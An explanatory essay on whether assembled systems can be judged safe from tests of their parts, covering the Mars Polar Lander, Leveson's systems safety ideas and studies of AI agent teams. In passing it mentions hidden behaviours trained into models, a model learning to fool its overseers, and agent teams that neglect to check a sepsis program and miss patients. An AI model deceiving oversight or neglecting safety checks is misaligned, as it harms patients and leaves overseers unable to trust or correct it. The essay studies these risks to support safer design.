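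Neurons have had mixed results as a tool for studying models. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Neurons need no labelled examples, so an auditor can use them to look for a suspected hidden behaviour even without examples of it. They have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

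## Can an assembled system be judged safe from tests of its parts?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong inside a language model has checked only one part of the system that people will use. Developers connect models to other software, to users and to other models, and the combination may do harm that no part would do alone. Engineers faced this problem in the 1950s while developing the Atlas and Titan missiles. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole system.

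### Safety and reliability

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that engineers often confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make chemicals while leaking poison, and a machine that often breaks down can be safe if it always stops harmlessly. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, told the trade magazine Control that safety is "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". This is emergence in Wimsatt's weak sense, in which a property depends on how the parts are organised.

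Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and combines the estimates. The method assumes that the parts fail independently, that each behaves the same way alone as in the whole, and that events follow in a chain without feedback. Suppose each of two cooling pumps fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on one day in a million. But if a flood disables both on one day in 10,000, they fail together about a hundred times as often.

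Analysts can add floods to the calculation once they think of them. Leveson's more serious objection is that the calculation covers only component failures, and some accidents happen when no component has failed. She calls these component interaction accidents. Making the parts more reliable doesn't prevent them, and neither does adding spare copies, since two copies of the same program produce the same error.

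### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. When the lander unfolded its legs during the descent, the jolt made the sensors in them briefly signal that it had landed. The computer stored this signal, and when it began to act on the sensors' readings at a height of 40 metres, it shut down the engines. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second. Thomas (2024) traces the sequence in *STPA Introduction* and finds that each part did what its designers had specified.

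The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause of its loss is uncertain. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from the NASA laboratory that managed the project, found compelling evidence for the engine shutdown but could not rule out six other causes. It is also questionable whether the software met its specification. Dr. Dobb's explains that engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the requirement did not describe them, so the programmers did not allow for them properly.

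Part-by-part analysis had found the hazard before the landing. More than 50 experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong, which included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. They were satisfied with the contractor's description of the software and its testing. But nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander set up as it would fly, and NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that engineers did not repeat the full leg test after correcting some wiring. The accident is therefore good evidence against trusting a description of how parts interact, but weaker evidence against analysing a system into parts.

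Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst lists each controller, the commands it can give, the feedback it receives and the assumptions it acts on, then asks when each command would be dangerous. For the lander, one dangerous case is "shutting down the engines before landing", so the analyst then asks what could make the computer wrongly register a landing. This is still reductionist analysis, but unlike the older method, it starts with the relations between the parts.

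### The argument applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside brought Leveson's argument to AI safety in 2022, and Hendrycks's case against mechanistic interpretability rests on similar ideas. The two describe neural networks and the organisations that build them as complex systems. In their view, someone who studies the parts separately and combines the results wrongly assumes that separating them changes nothing, and studying the parts in pairs does not solve this. They also think it is a mistake to look for one root cause of an accident. Deadlines, competition, safety budgets and an organisation's attitude to safety can all contribute, even if nobody can trace an accident to any one of them.

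One reader objected that this treats reductionism as if it could only add parts together. The reader argued that reductionist analysis can handle nonlinear systems if it uses statistics, differential equations and iteration, as epidemic models do. Such a model repeatedly applies a rule for how one person infects another. Infections grow quickly at first and then slow down as fewer people remain to infect, although no single infection has that pattern.

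The reader is right, and much of the evidence from physics and ecology supports the point. But the reader also concedes that these methods may give only statistical claims, and that limitation matters more in safety than in most fields. An epidemic model can be useful if it predicts next month's cases to within 20 per cent, but a safety analyst may need to know whether something happens once in a million uses or never.

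Other readers doubted that lessons from industrial accidents would transfer to AI, because aircraft designers can learn from crashes but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Hendrycks and Woodside had partly anticipated this objection, and proposed relying on practices that had worked across many dangerous industries. They also recommended spreading research over many approaches, as investors do with their money. Another reader replied that investors diversify to reduce variance, whereas safety researchers want the largest expected reduction in risk. Diversification could still make sense if each approach brings diminishing returns.

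In 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a related argument about controlling neural networks. He pointed out that new roads can attract enough drivers to worsen congestion, and that low doses of an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria. Neural networks adapt too, so he expects simple attempts to control them to have unintended effects. One of his recommendations is to start training with good oversight, because a model that first learns to fool careless overseers could gradually learn to fool careful ones. A commenter answered that no oversight will be good enough once models are much more capable than the people overseeing them.

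Steinhardt's examples, which GPT-4 supplied, show that control can backfire but not how often. He considers the objection that neurons, unlike drivers or bacteria, are not agents with their own aims. He replies that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, and that a network in use is part of a larger system of people and other models. The second point has held up better, since developers now run many models together.

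### Teams of agents that are safe alone

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and work through a task over many steps. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, which Anthropic had already trained to behave safely.

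In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents had to choose between treating enough patients to save lives and staying within the budget. In the other task, they built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

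The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Someone who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either gap, and a good team result on the news task would have been falsely reassuring about the sepsis task.

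Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had taken these steps. They observed the agents' behaviour but did not control it, so the result does not prove that it caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the gap.

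Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety lead, who could change any part of the program, with a document in which the manager set out the safety goals. On the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 points, the document alone by 15.2, and the two together by 31.8. The combined gain is about 10 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the effects of the remedies don't add up either. One likely reason is that no team can catch more than 100 per cent of cases.

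The researchers chose these two tasks because earlier work had found gaps in them, so the results do not show how common such gaps are. In a further test on ten consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap, but most other models had smaller ones.

### One agent for each user

In those teams, all the agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share a scarce resource. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios of four kinds.

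In the first kind, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, a team whose agents could send messages achieved 30 per cent, and a team without messages achieved 7 per cent. Agents in larger teams were also more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

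In the second kind, agents had to find urgent appointments in a clinic's full calendar. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the coordinator 85 per cent. In 80 per cent of the cases that the team missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the problem. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 did better when its agents could not message each other, though they could still read shared patient notes.

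The other two kinds were a queue for merging software changes and group bookings made through personal assistants. Teams did worse than the coordinator in both. In the group bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, which nearly always reached the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in view only about half to two thirds of the time when it committed to the order.

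Each kind of scenario had a remedy, but the remedy differed between them. With Opus 5, clearer booking rules raised the clinic teams' success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84 per cent. A team lead helped in the computing budget scenario. For group bookings, letting only a lead place the order did no better than rerunning the failed attempts. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failures with Opus 5, compared with 46 per cent for a rerun.

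The coordinator is a demanding standard because it has everyone's requests and the authority to settle conflicts, and strangers' agents in a shared calendar would have neither. The comparison therefore measures how much performance is lost by dividing up the work more than any fault in the agents.

### Testing the assembled system

After the lander's loss, the JPL Special Review Board told its laboratory to "test as you fly, and fly as you test". Testing a system as it will fly can catch interactions that nobody thought to list, but it can be expensive. The lander project had about half the budget of the previous Mars landing, and many of its staff worked 60-hour weeks. The same rocket carried two small probes designed to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second. Engineers ran more than 50 impact tests on the probes' parts but, the board reports, none on a complete probe, because of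 cost, schedule and technical difficulty. Both probes were lost, and the board could not determine why.

Testing whole teams of AI agents also takes a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each with teams of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, or 46 million per scenario. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without that failure, or 138 billion tokens for a single scenario. Showing with the same confidence that it happens less than once in a million runs would take 138 trillion. The result applies only to the system as tested, so a developer who changes the model or its tools may have to repeat the tests, as the lander's engineers should have done after correcting the wiring.

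When a full test is impossible, engineers often simulate the system. The lander's designers did this to save money. The board thought the policy reasonable in general, but found that some of their models had not been properly checked against experiments. A simulation can run a million landings, but it will miss any interaction that the engineers left out of it.

### Limiting the connections

Designers can also make a system nearly decomposable by allowing only a few well-defined connections between its parts. Nine agents who can all message each other have 36 possible links, but a manager and eight programmers who message only the manager have eight. With fewer links to check, an analyst can study more of the system one piece at a time.

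Removing links between the parts often makes the system less capable. The Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget lost about three quarters of the value they achieved when they could not exchange messages. Removing links may also separate the parts less than it seems to. The programmers in Srinivasan and colleagues' ordinary teams could not message each other, yet those teams had the large safety gaps. The programmers still worked on the same files, and each depended on the others to make the finished program safe. Agents belonging to different users may likewise compete for the same appointment without any direct link.

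### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system to a few users, watch for problems, and expand only if it works well. This tests the real system in real conditions, but it delays the benefits and exposes the first users to any faults the earlier tests missed. It also works only if someone can see what went wrong. The lander's designers had saved money by not transmitting data during the descent. The board called that decision indefensible for the wider Mars programme because it left later missions so little to learn from.

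A small release is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If a failure happens once in a million uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. After full release, ten million uses would produce about ten such failures. Leveson accepts that engineers should learn from accidents but argues that they need to put more effort into preventing the first one when a single accident can do severe damage.

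A small trial can also miss a common failure that appears only at a larger scale. A developer who tested Sonnet 5 only in groups of four researchers would see about two thirds of the agents take part, and would not learn that nine out of ten would do nothing in a group of sixteen.
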